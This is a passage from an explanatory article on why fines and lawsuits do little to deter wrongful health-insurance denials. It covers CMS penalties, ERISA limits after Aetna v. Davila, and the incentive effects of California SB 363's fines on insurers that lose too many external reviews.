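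Medicare Advantage insurers reversed roughly 380,000 prior authorization denials on appeal in 2024. Even if the whole $3 million in fines had been for denials like these, it would have come to about $8 per denial. CMS's *2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* also lists stronger penalties, namely intermediate sanctions, which can include a ban on enrolling new members, and termination of a company's contract. Either could cost an insurer far more than the fines, but they deter wrongful denials only if insurers think CMS might impose them for such denials.

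California allows civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, well above the $9,900 in the example. But if the regulator found and fined only one wrongful denial in 1,000, even the maximum fine would average only $25 per wrongful denial. In that case, finding more wrongful denials would matter more than raising the maximum fine.

Lawsuits can cost insurers much more. Under the bad-faith laws of many US states, an insurer that unreasonably refuses a valid claim may owe damages for the resulting harm on top of the claim, and sometimes punitive damages. *Nationwide’s $47M punitive award wiped* (Santiago, 2026) describes a case outside health insurance in which a court struck $47 million in punitive damages from a $103 million verdict but left the finding of bad faith in place. Even rare verdicts could make wrongful denials unprofitable, since one $10 million award for every 11,000 denials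 would cancel the $895 gain on each. Insurers can't predict such awards well, which probably makes it harder to profit by targeting people who seem unlikely to appeal, though those people are presumably also unlikely to sue.

Most Americans with insurance through an employer can't use these laws against a health plan. The federal law on employee benefits, ERISA, lets them sue for the benefit the plan denied, but not for the harm the denial caused or for punitive damages, according to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Holds That ERISA Preempts State Law Claims Against HMOs*. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held that patients can't get around this limit by suing under state law or by framing their case as an injury claim instead of a contract claim. *ERISA Remedies, Welfare Benefits, and Bad Faith* (Stris, 2009) quotes Justice Ginsburg calling the result a "regulatory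 vacuum".

This leaves F in the formula close to zero for employer plans. A patient who wins gets the $1,000 the plan should have paid, and the insurer loses little else besides legal costs. If untreated cancer spreads while the patient is fighting a denial, ERISA doesn't make the plan pay for that harm.

### Fining insurers for high overturn rates

California's Senate Bill 363 would have fined insurers that lost too many external reviews, which the state calls independent medical reviews. It would have applied to insurers with at least ten reviews a year. If an insurer lost more than half of its reviews for either physical or behavioral care, each lost case above the halfway mark would have been a separate violation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 363* (2025), the minimum fines were $25,000 for the first violation, $50,000 for the second and $500,000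 for each one after that. KFF Health News reported that an earlier version set the later fines at $1 million each.

The bill passed the state Senate 29–8, but an Assembly committee blocked it on August 13, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 363* (2025). The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

Many insurers would have faced penalties. In 2023, patients at plans overseen by the main regulator got the care they wanted in about 72 percent of 2,838 reviews. Reviewers overturned the denial in 51 percent, and the insurer reversed it after the patient filed in another 21 percent. An insurer that had 100 reviews, with patients succeeding in 72, would have 22 violations and owe at least $10,075,000. These fines are very large, but so is the break-even penalty when almost nobody contests, and very few denials reach external review.

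Children Now, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, argued that fines would give insurers a reason to avoid baseless denials. Insurers replied that qualified doctors often disagree about what a patient needs, and that the bill would punish honest differences of opinion. An association of physician groups warned that the fines could destabilize small organizations and did not account for how many denials each had issued. The rule is indeed erratic when an insurer has few reviews. An insurer with ten reviews a year, all for physical care, would cross the threshold by chance about one year in six, even if reviewers would overturn only 40 percent of its denials in the long run.

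A penalty on overturn rates can also encourage an insurer to defend bad decisions. This risk is greatest if the rate is based on internal appeals, which the insurer decides itself. In the earlier example with 60 valid appeals out of 74, an insurer could lower its overturn rate from 81 percent to zero by rejecting every appeal. SB 363 avoided this by counting only external reviews, but some patients would give up before reaching one.

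The bill also counted cases in which the insurer reversed its denial after the patient had filed for review. Without that provision, an insurer could avoid every fine by reversing its denials just before the decision. But the provision also gives an insurer above the threshold a reason to keep defending a denial. Reversing it adds a certain $500,000 fine, while defending a case with an 80 percent chance of losing adds $400,000 on average and makes the patient wait longer for care.

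An insurer could lower its overturn rate by denying more requests. Suppose it loses 40 of 60 reviews, or 67 percent. If it issued more denials that were easy to defend and won another 20 reviews as a result, the rate would fall to 50 percent and it would owe no penalty, even though the number of wrongful denials would be the same.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 363, had earlier proposed automatically sending certain denials of mental health care for people under 26 to external review. The overturn rate would then have covered every such denial instead of only those that people contested. Bills to do this failed in 2023 and 2024.

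Random checks would give the regulator similar information without a review of every case. The regulator expected SB 363 to cost it about $5.7 million a year by 2030. At $200 per review, that would pay for re-examining about 480 randomly chosen denials a year from each of the 59 full-service health plans it counted in 2023.
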